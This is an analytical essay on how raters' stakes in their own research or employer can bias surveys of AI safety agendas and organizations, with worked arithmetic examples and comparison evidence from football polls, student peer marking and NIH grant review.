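# Self-interest when AI safety researchers rate research agendas and organizations

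## How raters' stakes can distort a survey of a small field

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, either in the hands of people who misuse them or because the systems pursue goals that nobody intended. They work on many separate agendas, or lines of research with their own aims and methods. Interpretability researchers try to figure out what a model is doing from its internal computations. Others evaluate capabilities by testing what a model can do, for example whether it could help somebody break into a power company's network. Much of this work depends on philanthropic money, and one way for donors and grantmakers to choose which agendas and organizations to fund is to ask the researchers.

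In the simplest kind of survey, respondents rate how promising each listed agenda or organization looks on a scale of 1 to 5. Some organizers split promise into importance (how much success would reduce the risk) and tractability (how much progress extra money would bring). In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tied importance to preventing harms of more than 100 deaths or $10 billion, and tractability to what about $10 million could achieve in two years, then multiplied the two averages to get a single score. Other organizers ask for exchange rates instead. For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, 50 people with experience in the field estimated how many extra technical researchers things like a new AI journalist or a new think tank would be worth.

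Most people who answer a survey of a small field work in the areas they are rating, since hardly anyone else knows enough to have an opinion. O'Brien and colleagues built their invitation list around researchers who were first author on publications that exemplified each research area, and encouraged respondents to rate only areas they had expertise in. This is a sensible way to find knowledgeable raters, but it also very reliably selects people with a stake in the results.

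Donors put up with this because they have little else to go on. A charity that hands out bed nets can compare malaria cases in villages with and without them, but nobody can count catastrophes that didn't happen. As a result, an AI safety project can gain users, citations and funding while doing nothing about the risk or making it worse, and the people running it may never notice. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (Brinkman et al., 2026) calls this "hidden failure" and quotes Holden Karnofsky, a veteran of the field, who puts the odds that ambitious work on AI does more good than harm at barely above even.

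Deferring to experts also saves time. *Lightcone Commons* (Oliver Habryka, 2026) announces a platform on which donors can delegate their giving to evaluators they choose. Habryka recommends that donors set aside about 10 hours to decide which evaluators to trust, or about 50 if they want to pick the projects themselves.

Expert opinion substitutes for a measurement that nobody can make. If the opinion is inflated, no later result will reveal it.

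### The ties that give a rater something to gain

A stake here is any tie that gives a rater something to gain from a rating. The most direct one is the rater's own research. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024 and asked, among other things, which research direction would reduce existential risk the most. Gillian Hadfield favoured work on "normative competence", an AI system's ability to infer the rules of a society by observing it, and was running experiments on the topic at the time. The answer is not sinister, since researchers can be expected to believe in their work, but a donor who acted on it would be sending money towards Hadfield.

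Raters can also have a stake in how their employer is rated. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was one of twelve evaluators in a 2025 grant round whose results appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The round recommended about $1.6 million for MIRI. Evaluators on the main track, where Soares sat, accounted for only $46,000 of that, and nearly all the rest came from a separate track with different evaluators. The fact that a rater could gain from a rating doesn't show that the rater distorted it.

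Raters can also have a stake in their former employers. Some of McLean's interviewees worried that safety researchers at the big AI companies have an incentive to see their own company win the race, and that contracts restrict what staff can say about an employer even after they leave, in some cases for life. A former employee who still holds shares has a financial stake as well.

Raters may also share funders with the organizations they rate, which is hard to avoid in this field. The 2026 digest *ai safety funder bulletin* reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, donated about $400 million to AI safety in 2025. That is roughly 70% of the approximately $554 million from all the funders in the digest, though some money may be counted twice. Two organizations that look independent can easily depend on the same donor. Epoch AI, which forecasts AI capabilities, and Redwood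 Research, which develops safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get around them, have both received money from Open Philanthropy. An Epoch researcher who rates Redwood's work therefore has a stake in it, though it's less clear whether that stake favors a high or low rating. A good result for Redwood might encourage the common funder to spend more on the whole field, or it might draw money away from Epoch.

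People in a small field also know each other. *Request for Feedback*, a draft conflict-of-interest policy for the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, shows how many kinds of ties this can involve. A fund member would have to disclose living with an applicant, being close friends with one (roughly four hours a month of one-on-one or small-group time), or having a joint project with at least $10,000 at stake or more than 50 hours of work in it. The draft also lists a shared week-long silent meditation retreat among the things a member might want to mention. Only a current or recent romantic relationship or a close family tie would be enough by itself for recusal, meaning that the member does not vote on the grant.

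### Why a researcher may rate their own work highly

A self-rating is a rating from someone who works on the agenda or at the organization being rated, and an outsider rating is one from someone with no recorded stake in it. If an agenda's self-ratings average well above its outsider ratings, there are at least four possible explanations, so the gap alone doesn't show that insiders are inflating their ratings out of self-interest.

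The obvious stake is material. If donors read the results, a higher rating can lead to grants, salaries and new hires, and a researcher whose agenda goes out of fashion may have to start again on something else. These stakes can distort ratings even if nobody lies. Holly Elmore, another of McLean's interviewees, accused people in AI safety of motivated reasoning, saying they persuade themselves that the work they find fun is also the best way to save the world.

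Loyalty can also distort ratings, even when the rater has nothing to gain. A researcher who left a lab years ago, holds no shares in it and will never go back may still rate it higher because friends work there, or because the people there agreed with the researcher in an old dispute. This is in-group favouritism, the tendency to rate people or organizations higher because they are allies. It is harder to detect than self-interest because questions about jobs and grants won't reveal it.

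Inside knowledge is a more respectable reason, since people on a project have seen the unpublished results and know whether the team is any good. In the discussion under *Request for Feedback*, the drafter explains that for most grants only one or two fund members know enough to judge the application, and those members tend to be the ones with conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* similarly argues that ruling out every grant with a personal connection would mean passing over some of the best opportunities. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) advises donors to give where they have local knowledge that others lack.

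These are all grant evaluators' opinions about how grants should work, and none comes with data showing that well-connected evaluators pick better projects. Insiders know about the failed experiments as well as the promising ones, so inside knowledge should lower some self-ratings. If insiders rated their own agenda higher than outsiders did in nearly every case, inside knowledge alone probably couldn't explain it.

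The remaining possibility is that the researcher chose the work because it looked best. Someone who thinks interpretability is the most promising agenda will tend to work on it, and will then rate it highly because of the same opinion, which they held before they had a stake in it.

When researchers join the agenda they already rate higher, self-ratings can end up well above outsider ratings without any favouritism. Suppose two agendas are each worth 3.5 on the five-point scale. Researchers can't see the true value, so they form an honest impression of each agenda, and each impression is independently a 3 or a 4 with equal probability. Everyone then joins the agenda that looks better to them, choosing at random if there's a tie. Three quarters of researchers will have a 4 for at least one agenda, so the average self-rating is 3.75. Three quarters will also have a 3 for at least one, so the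 average rating of the agenda they passed over is 3.25, half a point lower.

Of these four reasons, only self-interest and loyalty count as bias here, because they raise ratings for reasons unrelated to the work's quality. Honest selection can still make self-ratings too high. In the toy case, they are 3.75 when the true value is 3.5. But the outsiders' ratings are too low by the same amount, and if everybody answers, the average for each agenda is 3.5, so discarding the self-ratings would make the result less accurate.

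One rating isn't enough to tell why the rater gave it. Self-interest would explain Hadfield's answer about normative competence, but so would loyalty to a research community, knowing the subject better than anyone else in the sample, or having picked the topic because it seemed the most important.

### How a worse-rated agenda can come out on top

Working out the effect on a ranking requires two more quantities. The own-work premium is how much higher self-ratings are than outsider ratings of the same item, after adjusting for rater generosity, which is a rater's tendency to give high or low marks to everything. For example, a researcher who gives every agenda a 5, including their own, isn't favouring their own work. The own share is the fraction of an item's ratings that are self-ratings.

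In an invented example, agendas A and B each receive 100 ratings from equally generous people. Outsiders prefer B, and insiders on both agendas add 0.8 to their ratings of their own work. The only other difference is that many of A's researchers filled in the survey and few of B's did.

| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider ratings | 60, averaging 3.6 | 95, averaging 3.8 |
| Self-ratings | 40, averaging 4.4 | 5, averaging 4.6 |
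| Own share | 40% | 5% |
| Published mean | 3.92 | 3.84 |

A wins, even though outsiders thought B was better and A's researchers were no more biased than B's. The arithmetic behind this is simple:

published mean = outsider mean + (own-work premium × own share)

The added term is 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32 for A and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for B. This term is the distortion if the premium is pure bias. But if the premium partly reflects inside knowledge, part of the term is useful information, and outsiders' ratings are no longer the right benchmark.

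The order flips when the premium, multiplied by the difference between the two own shares, is bigger than the gap between the outsider means. In the example, that product is 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28, and the gap is 0.2. B would have kept its lead if the premium had been below about 0.57. It would also have kept its lead with the full premium of 0.8 if 40% of its ratings had been self-ratings too, because the published means would have been 3.92 and 4.12, both inflated but in the right order. A premium of only 0.3 is enough to reverse the ranking if the own shares are 90% and 10%. Whether a ranking can be trusted therefore depends on who responded as well as how biased they were.

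If only 10 of A's 40 insiders had replied, with the same average mark, A's mean would drop to 3.71 and B would win comfortably, even though no one had changed their mind. Whether 10 or 40 insiders reply might depend on whether someone posted the survey link in their lab's group chat.

The distortion is larger when an area has few raters. Among the fifteen top-ranked areas in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, the number of importance ratings ranged from 3 to 16. With a premium of 0.8, one self-rating among three would raise an area's mean by 0.27, while one among sixteen would raise it by 0.05. Multiplying importance by tractability amplifies the distortion. If A and B had the means in the table on both questions, B would have the higher product based on outsiders' ratings alone, 14.4 to 13.0, but A would lead in the published scores, 15.4 to 14.7.

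The five-point scale slightly offsets this effect, at least for agendas that are already popular, and leaves middling agendas the most room to gain. If outsiders give an agenda 4.5, its insiders can't average more than 5, so the premium can't exceed 0.5.

Unequal turnout can distort a survey's results even when nobody is biased. In the toy case with two equally good agendas, the scores came out right because everyone answered. If only the people working on one agenda had replied, it would have scored 3.75 and the other 3.25.

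All of this assumes that the organizer knows who the outsiders are. Former employees, close friends and people with the same funder don't work on the agenda, so they will be counted as outsiders unless someone asks about their ties. Suppose 15 of agenda A's 60 apparent outsiders are old friends of the team who each rate it 0.4 higher than they otherwise would. The apparent outsider mean rises from 3.6 to 3.7, and A's published mean rises from 3.92 to 3.98. The measured premium falls from 0.8 to 0.7, so the survey would look less biased even though its result is more distorted.

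## What AI safety surveys reveal about raters' stakes

No published survey of AI safety researchers compares their ratings of their own agendas or organizations with outsiders' ratings of the same ones. That comparison requires a record of which raters work on each item and enough ratings from people who don't. Existing surveys lack one or both, mostly because their organizers wanted to measure opinion in the field rather than bias. The surveys still contain some indirect evidence of bias, and they show that stakes can affect the results even before the rating begins.

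### A ranking without an outsider baseline

O'Brien and colleagues produced the most detailed ranking of agendas, using ratings they collected between December 2024 and March 2025. They invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 rated at least one of 105 research areas, for a total of 546 assessments, or about five per area. They explained on the form's opening page that the results would guide philanthropic and government funders, so respondents knew that a high rating might bring money to an area.

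Respondents picked the categories that matched their expertise from a list of 20, then rated the handful of areas in each. At the end they could answer questions about their position, experience, type of employer and discipline. Of the 43 who did, 84% listed computer science or machine learning as their discipline. Respondents didn't have to say which of the 105 areas they worked on, and they stayed anonymous unless they left a name.

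O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check whether experts favoured their own areas. They hope that steering respondents towards their own areas of expertise at least made the bias more uniform. For future surveys, they suggest using a broader sample, or asking respondents for their areas of expertise and including the answers in the analysis.

Raters' bias toward their own work can cancel out when areas are compared, but only if it raises every area's mean rating by the same amount. If every rating came from someone who worked on the area, and everyone added exactly 0.5 to their own work, every mean would rise by 0.5 and the order would stay the same. In general, the own-work premium (how much raters add to their own area) multiplied by the own share (the fraction of an area's ratings that come from people who work on it) must be the same for every area.

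Steering can't guarantee equal own shares, because it sorts people by category while the ranking compares areas within categories. One category is scalable oversight, where researchers look for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. The results for its five areas are below, with the number of ratings in parentheses.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
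| Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) |
| Better ways to elicit human preferences | 3.60 (10) | 3.67 (9) |
| Recursive reward modeling | 3.22 (9) | 3.13 (8) |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 3.10 (10) | 2.80 (10) |

Judging by the counts, about ten people picked this category and rated nearly everything in it. Any of them who worked only on debate, in which AI models argue against each other in front of a human judge, gave one self-rating and four outsider ratings. If two of the ten worked on debate, none worked on iterated distillation and amplification (using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones), and the premium was 0.8, debate would have gained 0.16 on importance, more than its lead of 0.10. The data probably contain outsider ratings, but nobody can identify them.

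The premium probably also differs across areas. If debate falls out of favour, the founder of a nonprofit that works only on debate might lose the organization, while a tenured professor who once wrote a paper on it loses little.

Even a perfectly uniform premium wouldn't quite cancel in this survey, because the final score is importance multiplied by tractability. If *I* and *T* are the published means and *p* is the premium in both, the score without the premium would be

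(*I* − *p*)(*T* − *p*) = *IT* − *p*(*I* + *T*) + *p*²

An area's score is the product of its two mean ratings. When two areas have the same score, the premium accounts for more of the score of the area whose means are further apart, because those means have a larger sum. Research on how language models reason scored 17.5 (5.00 × 3.50), and evaluation methodology scored 17.4 (4.14 × 4.20). Subtracting a premium of 0.8 from all four means changes the scores to 11.3 and 11.4, which puts evaluation methodology ahead. This is a minor problem because only areas with nearly equal scores will swap places.

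If raters all inflate scores for their own areas by the same amount, this distorts claims about absolute quality more than comparisons between areas. Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area a 4 or higher on both questions, and O'Brien and colleagues call this broad optimism a strong signal for funders. But almost any researcher can name something in their own field that deserves money, whether or not the field as a whole is promising.

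For a few areas, readers can work out the individual ratings from the published means and variances. Sixteen people rated the tractability of detecting latent capabilities, which are abilities that a model has but doesn't show in ordinary tests. The mean was 4.25 and the variance 0.20, which only twelve 4s and four 5s can produce. If eight of the raters were insiders and they gave all four 5s, insiders would have averaged 4.5 and outsiders 4.0. Insiders could have averaged at least 0.8 more than outsiders only if there were five insiders or fewer. This limits how much the two groups can have differed on that question, but it doesn't rule out inflation, since all 16 raters could have been insiders who marked generously.

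Seven people rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis, a branch of interpretability that traces which parts of a model produce a given behaviour. Their ratings had a mean of 3.43 and a variance of 2.95, which implies that four or five people gave it a 4 or 5, the rest gave it a 1 or 2, and nobody chose the neutral 3. If the high ratings all came from people who work on circuits and the low ratings from people who don't, the premium researchers place on their own work is very large. But it is equally possible that all seven are interpretability researchers who honestly disagree about which methods work.

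Some experts didn't promote their own field. The analysis of optimization and loss landscapes, a branch of deep learning theory, ranked lowest of all the areas, with 2.00 for importance and 2.33 for tractability. All three of its raters had chosen deep learning theory as a match for their expertise. But three people is a very small sample, and a theorist paid by a university department may not care much what AI safety donors think.

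Which areas got a score also depended on turnout. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. They noticed the gaps during the survey and sent 45 extra invitations to experts in neglected categories, but some areas still had too few ratings. A donor reading the ranking can't tell whether experts thought poorly of privacy research or didn't fill in the survey.

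### The guest list and the reading list

O'Brien and colleagues at least mainly used publications to decide whom to invite. A more recent survey covered attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small private gathering for leaders in the field of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). In February 2026 the organizers asked attendees which problems should get more or fewer resources, and they published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them.

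The most popular cause was preventing AI-enabled human takeover, for example by a permanent authoritarian state. It averaged +0.78 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems themselves seize control, averaged −0.14. Respondents could also pick up to three of 14 sub-fields that most needed a significant increase in resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth, far behind advocacy and policy.

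In the online discussion of the results, one critic described a loop in which organizers invite people partly because they agree with a certain cluster of ideas, ask them to read memos by that cluster's most central people, poll them, and then present the answers as the view of the field's leaders. Several widely read memos had argued for more work on AI-enabled takeover. The critic guessed that the invitees represent about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

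A second critic listed five groups with their own views on existential risk, including MIRI, academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The critic was more bothered that the average combined the views of a few real thought leaders with those of many people who weren't.

The organizer accepted that the event selected for certain views but thought the critics overstated the influence of the memos. The team highlighted some memos at the start but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and some of its own picks did worse than others. Many attendees had probably thought about these questions long before, and many probably answered before they read anything, though the organizer admitted to lacking full data on this. Comparing early answers with late ones would help show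 how much the memos influenced them.

This dispute is mostly about in-group favouritism. An attendee may want more work on AI-enabled takeover because respected friends have written memos about it, even if the attendee has nothing to gain from that answer. Excluding people from rating their own agenda wouldn't remove the friends' influence.

Whether the low score for technical research is evidence against self-promotion depends on who responded. If most respondents did technical work, they were recommending that extra resources go to other people. If most worked in policy and advocacy, they put their own fields at the top. The published results aren't broken down by job, so we can't tell which is closer to the truth. They are broken down by expected timelines. People who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, and people who expected it later leaned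 clearly towards less.

The question's wording also means that a low score doesn't always reflect a low opinion of the work. The organizers asked about resources "on the current margin", so a researcher who thinks highly of interpretability but believes it already has enough money could honestly vote for less of it. The first critic suspected that some attendees assumed a fixed budget, where every increase requires a cut elsewhere, while others voted to expand nearly everything.

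### Organizers with agendas of their own

Survey organizers can also have a stake. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* presents a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The company also does alignment research and openly prefers neglected approaches, most of which it would classify as theory.

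The survey's respondents disagreed with the sponsor: they were most excited about evaluations and interpretability and least excited about theoretical work. If the sponsor's preference influenced the ratings at all, it didn't influence them enough to produce the result the sponsor would have liked.

AE Studio's preference shows in how it interprets the ratings. The company suspects that researchers like evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious, and concludes that neglected approaches deserve more attention. It's hard to see which ratings could have counted against that conclusion. If respondents had favored theory, their ratings would have supported the company's plans directly, and because they didn't, the company can count theory as neglected. But respondents also said that current research isn't on track to solve alignment and doesn't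 cover the plausible approaches well, which is some independent support for trying other approaches.

The same survey also produced a piece of evidence about loyalty. For each eligible respondent, AE Studio donated $40 to an organization of the respondent's choice. Alignment researchers chose AI Safety Camp, which helps newcomers start research projects, for 37 of their 93 donations, and MATS, which pairs trainee researchers with mentors, for 26. Some respondents said they worked at four of the six recipients, including these two, and those four received 80 of the 93 donations.

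This is suggestive at best. An organization is on the list if at least one respondent named it, and naming an employer was optional. One AI Safety Camp employee can't account for 37 choices, but former participants might, and they could have chosen it out of gratitude or because of what they saw there. A stronger conclusion would require knowing how many respondents had been part of each organization and whether they chose it more often than other respondents did.

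A commenter who quit the survey halfway through suspected that the respondents were mostly junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of them had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for over a year. Both could be right, since someone who finished a training programme 18 months ago and lives on a small grant fits both descriptions. A sample with many recent trainees would also help explain why two training programmes got two thirds of the donations.

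AE Studio released its anonymized data, but a respondent's employer is a poor guide to whether they are rating their own agenda. Anthropic, for instance, employs people who work on interpretability, evaluations and much else.

More recently, a research group called CaML has been polling the field to help decide what to work on. It posted the first round, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026), in June 2026. The questions reflect the group's interests. They include whether aligning AI to humans will avoid moral catastrophes for animals and for digital minds, and whether research on the suffering of digital minds is tractable enough to work on. CaML has good reason to want honest answers because it is planning its own research, but a list like this can't reveal that respondents would rather talk about something else.

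In a later round, the organizers put 14 statements to a panel before opening them to everyone. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* describes the 14 panellists as mostly focused on s-risk, the risk of suffering on an enormous scale. One statement was that, at the margin, s-risk work in AI matters more than work on existential risk. Most of the panellists were therefore comparing their own field with one that competes for the same money.

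CaML planned to compare the panel's answers with those of the wider community, which is about as close as any AI safety survey comes to comparing insiders with outsiders. If the panel favored s-risk work more than the community did, self-interest would be only one explanation. Another is that people who specialize in s-risk usually do so because they already think it matters more. The community's answers may also include those of people who work on s-risk, because anyone on the forum can vote.

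### When the organizer knows where people work

Some survey organizers recorded respondents' employers, and answers can differ widely between employers. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger (2021) approached about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity hadn't done enough technical AI safety research. Of the 44 who answered, 27 named an employer, and five of those worked at MIRI, as did Bensinger.

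The five MIRI staff gave a mean of 70%, while the other 22 respondents who named an employer gave about 19%. A high number makes technical safety research look more valuable, and MIRI's work was technical safety research, so the answers fit its interests. Including the MIRI staff raises the mean from about 19% to 28%.

Self-interest is a weak explanation for this gap, however. Technical safety researchers at other organizations would also benefit from a high estimate, but most of them gave much lower ones. It seems more likely that people who expect AI to end badly are drawn to MIRI, and that working with like-minded colleagues there does little to make them more optimistic.

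Comparing respondents by type of work gives a slightly different result. Of the 15 technical safety researchers who named one of the research organizations on Bensinger's list, 10 put the probability above 10%, compared with one of the four who did only strategy research. This difference is in the direction that self-favouring would predict, but the strategy group had only four people.

Bensinger also worried about his own influence, since respondents may have known that he worked at MIRI and considered the risk high. A few years earlier, he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at these organizations would put the risk above 10%. In the survey, 11 of 19 (58%) did, so any pressure to please him wasn't strong enough to bring the result up to his prediction. He also checked turnout. MIRI staff made up about 15% of the people he approached and 19% of the respondents who named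 an employer, but 17 respondents left that field blank, so the real share could be higher.

In another survey that recorded where people worked, the difference between groups ran against the employers' apparent interest. For *New Survey* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts whether companies trying to build human-level AI should adopt 50 safety and governance practices, and 51 replied. Many of the practices, such as paying for outside audits or notifying the government before releasing a model, would burden the companies. Yet company staff agreed the most, averaging 1.54 on a scale from −2 to +2, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia.

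Employees who wanted to protect their company from extra obligations should have agreed less with the survey's statements. However, Schuett and colleagues chose people for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, so the company staff in the sample were probably not typical employees. One statement was that a significant fraction of a company's staff should work on safety, which could mean more colleagues and a bigger budget for someone on a safety team. That person can have an interest in a larger team and also in limiting the company's costs, and knowing only their employer doesn't show which interest is stronger.

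No single statement produced a significant difference between the sectors, even where one sector had an obvious interest. Academics, for example, would benefit if companies gave independent researchers access to their models. The overall gap may reflect company staff agreeing a bit more with every statement. But with 51 people in three groups, only a large difference on one statement would have been detectable. Outsiders can't take the analysis much further, because Schuett and colleagues published the ratings but withheld demographic data to protect respondents' identities.

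Recording raters' professional roles helps reveal self-interest only if the survey also asks them to rate agendas or organizations. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) sorted 111 AI experts into safety researchers, academics and industry professionals, then asked about their beliefs and how various arguments affected them. This can show whether safety researchers worry more than other experts, but not whether they overrate their own agendas.

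### Raters who compare notes

Most of these surveys collected private answers, but in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) had the raters talk to each other. He recruited six researchers from among friends and colleagues whose judgment he trusted, and asked them to estimate the relative value of nine grants. The grants ranged from $100,000 for projects such as AI Impacts to more than $1.1 million for AI safety research at UC Berkeley. Five of the six are named, but Sempere didn't record whether any of them had ties to the grantees or to Open Philanthropy.

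Before the discussion, the raters disagreed widely. One attributed 71% of the grants' total value to a single grant, for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI. After an hour of discussion, their ranges for each grant mostly overlapped. Sempere takes this as weak evidence of accuracy, though he mentions group pressure as another possible cause. He adds that convergence could be good if the raters had correctly identified who knew the most about each grant and deferred to that person.

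In a small field, the person who knows the most about a grant often has a stake in it. If that person persuades the other raters, the others' ratings will carry the same bias, and self-ratings will be no higher than outsider ratings. An organizer who wants both a discussion and a usable outsider baseline has to collect ratings before the discussion starts.

The experiment's estimates were also noisy. Five of the six raters made their first estimates twice, once by comparing pairs of grants and once by building a tree of comparisons. A rater's two ranges for the same grant often didn't overlap. If ratings depend this much on the method, a sample of six is too small to reveal a moderate tendency to rate one's own work higher.

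### The nearest thing to a test

The most direct evidence on whether people favour their own part of the field comes from the informal grantmaking survey, which the blogger Scott Alexander ran among his readers. He received 61 responses and threw out 11, mostly because respondents failed a comprehension question. The survey measured value in units of one extra technical researcher graduating from a programme like MATS.

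Measuring value in technical researchers makes it fairly easy to look for favouritism between policy and technical work. If people overrate their own field, technical respondents should think a new policy expert or think tank is worth fewer technical researchers than policy respondents do. Alexander split the answers by policy and technical experience and found that this didn't change them enough to be interesting. He also tried weighting respondents by experience and by how much he personally trusted them, with the same result.

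This counts against a very large bias towards one's own field, which should have been visible in the split. A smaller bias could easily have gone unnoticed, because there were only 50 respondents, their estimates varied widely, and Alexander didn't publish figures for the difference. The split is also much coarser than the choices donors face. Interpretability and evaluations researchers both count as technical, so the split wouldn't reveal whether each group overrated its own agenda at the other's expense.

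A reader who reanalysed the data found that people who valued one policy option highly tended to value other policy options too, and that the same was true of outreach and of technical work. If these groupings don't match people's professional backgrounds, as Alexander's split suggests, they probably reflect opinions about AI more than jobs.

Alexander hadn't asked anyone to rate MATS, but he had used its graduates as the unit of value, which gave the programme a favourable number to quote. The median answers implied that a technical researcher was worth about $125,000, which Alexander rounded to $100,000. Someone from MATS pointed out that this was four to five times the cost of adding one more place to the programme. Another commenter objected that the last person admitted is usually weaker than the typical graduate, and that other people had already spent a lot of time preparing that person.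 A reader who admitted "I'm biased, of course" thought the results were far too pessimistic about government policy.

Alexander posted the raw answers without names or comments that might identify people. This protects respondents' privacy, but it also means nobody can compare think tank employees' views of think tanks with everyone else's. Estimates of how much people favor their own work have to come from other fields, where organizers recorded which evaluators had ties to the work they were evaluating.

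## How much evaluators favour themselves where it has been measured

To measure self-favouring, researchers need to know who has a stake in what, and they need an estimate of what an unbiased rating would have been. They have had both in settings outside AI safety, where they have compared football coaches' votes with computer rankings, students' marks for themselves with their marks for teammates, and grant committees' decisions with the citations the applicants' work later received. In all three settings people favoured their own side, though usually by much less than they could have.

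### How far people raise their own marks

Every week during the season, a panel of American college football coaches ranks the country's top 25 teams for *USA Today*. Coaches can vote for their own team, which gives them an open conflict of interest. From 2005 to 2010, the poll also helped decide which teams played in the most lucrative end-of-season games, called bowls. Kotchen and Potoski (2014), in *Conflicts of interest distort public evaluations*, compared individual coaches' ballots from those years with computer rankings of the same teams, which don't depend on votes.

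NCAA football coaches ranked their own team more than two places too high on average, and teams from their own conference (league) almost one place too high, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Study Shows NCAA Football Coaches are Biased in Weekly Rankings* (2011). They also gave higher places to teams they had beaten, which makes their own wins look more impressive.

A coach may have good reason to disagree with a computer ranking. He might know that his best player is about to return from injury, which past results can't show. But the coaches' votes also varied with the money at stake. The working-paper version, *Conflicts of Interest Distort Public Evaluations*, links one extra place in a coach's ranking to a bowl payoff of $3.3 million to $5 million. Conferences typically share bowl revenue among their members, so a coach can profit when another team from his conference does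 well. There is no obvious reason for inside knowledge or loyalty to grow with the payout, so at least part of the effect looks like self-interest.

Coaches' smaller bias towards teams in their conference can distort a team's ranking more than their larger bias towards their own team. Suppose 60 coaches vote, and six of them are in the same conference. If one of the six ranks his own team two places too high, he improves its average position by about 0.03 places. If the other five each rank that team 0.9 places too high, they add 0.075, more than twice as much. Removing his vote for his own team would leave most of the distortion in place. In a survey of AI safety agendas, the people working on an agenda can make up far more than a sixtieth of the raters, but their friends and former colleagues could still outnumber them.

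Students compete for a smaller prize, but the marks they give each other come closer to measuring the own-work premium directly. *Evaluating Yourself and Your Peers* (Ma, Riener and Xu, 2024) studied 2,376 first-year students at a Sino-British university in China, who analysed economic data in 415 groups, mostly of five or six. Afterwards they could mark each member's contribution, and the paper puts these marks on a scale of 0 to 10. The instructor divided each student's average mark by the highest average in the group and used the result to adjust the student's project grade. Students who took part had to mark themselves as well as their teammates in the first two years, but could mark only their teammates in the third.

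Students marked themselves 0.53 points higher than they marked their teammates, after adjustments for how generous each rater was and for both people's gender and exam results. The gap rises to 0.73 points if groups in which everyone ended up with the same mark are excluded. These were between a quarter and a third of the groups in those two years. Some may have agreed to give everyone full marks, and in others everyone may have done an equal share of the work.

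Almost no students gave themselves 10 and everyone else 0, as someone who cared only about the grade would have done. The marks also reflected ability to some extent, since each extra exam point predicted a mark about 0.018 higher. Marking oneself raised the mark by as much as 29 extra exam points would. This comparison probably overstates the favouritism, because exam results are only a rough guide to who did the work in a group project.

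On the other hand, the scale's upper limit hid some of the favouritism. In the first year, students gave their teammates about 9.1 out of 10 on average, so they could rate themselves at most 0.9 higher, and they rated themselves about 0.7 higher. In the second year, they could rate themselves about 0.65 higher and did so by 0.44. Both times they used roughly 70% of the available room, and they might have added more if the scale had gone higher.

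The gap between students' own marks and the marks they received also varied a lot. In the first year, men gave themselves 9.83 and received 8.59 from their teammates, while women gave themselves 9.69 and received 9.14. The gap was larger for students with weak exam results. This is partly because nearly everyone gave themselves almost 10, so the students whose teammates marked them lowest gained the most. The self-marks therefore helped weaker contributors catch up. They would have left the order within the group unchanged if everyone had taken part and exceeded their teammates' marks by the same amount. Researchers on an unpopular agenda could get similar help if insiders on every agenda give their own agenda a 5.

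The study can't show how many of these students were being selfish, because a student can honestly overestimate their share of the work. Someone who spent six evenings cleaning data remembers all six but sees only part of what their teammates did.

Banning self-marks in the third year barely changed how students marked their teammates. Men gave an average of 9.45, compared with 9.48 the year before, and women gave 9.30, compared with 9.31. Participation changed more, especially among men. When students had to mark themselves, 26% of men in the first year and 16% in the second didn't take part, compared with 8% in the third year. Among women, the share fell from 10–11% to 8%. Ma and colleagues suspect that some men, especially weaker students, were avoiding assessing themselves. However, they didn't assign students to the two systems at random, and other rules changed between years, so a different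 cohort or clearer instructions could explain some of the difference.

### Telling favouritism from better knowledge

A grantmaker who learns that insiders give higher ratings still needs to know whether those insiders are better informed. The economist Danielle Li measured favouritism and knowledge separately at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Committees of active scientists score NIH grant applications, and the scores almost entirely determine who gets money. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) concluded that reviewers are both more biased and better informed about work in their own area.

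The draft version, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), covers 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005 for the R01, a research grant worth $1.7 million on average. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. On average, 21.4% of applications were funded, and the chance of funding was 3.3 percentage points higher for each related permanent committee member. This raw difference is misleading because good scientists get cited more and also write better applications. Adjusting for the applicant's track record cut it to 1.5 points, and some of the remainder could still have come from quality that the record didn't capture.

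To deal with this, Li used the way NIH staffs its committees. Permanent members serve four-year terms, and temporary members join as needed. The two groups have similar publication records, and many people serve in both roles at different times. But permanent members have more influence because they typically write the initial assessments of eight to ten applications per meeting, while temporary members write one or two.

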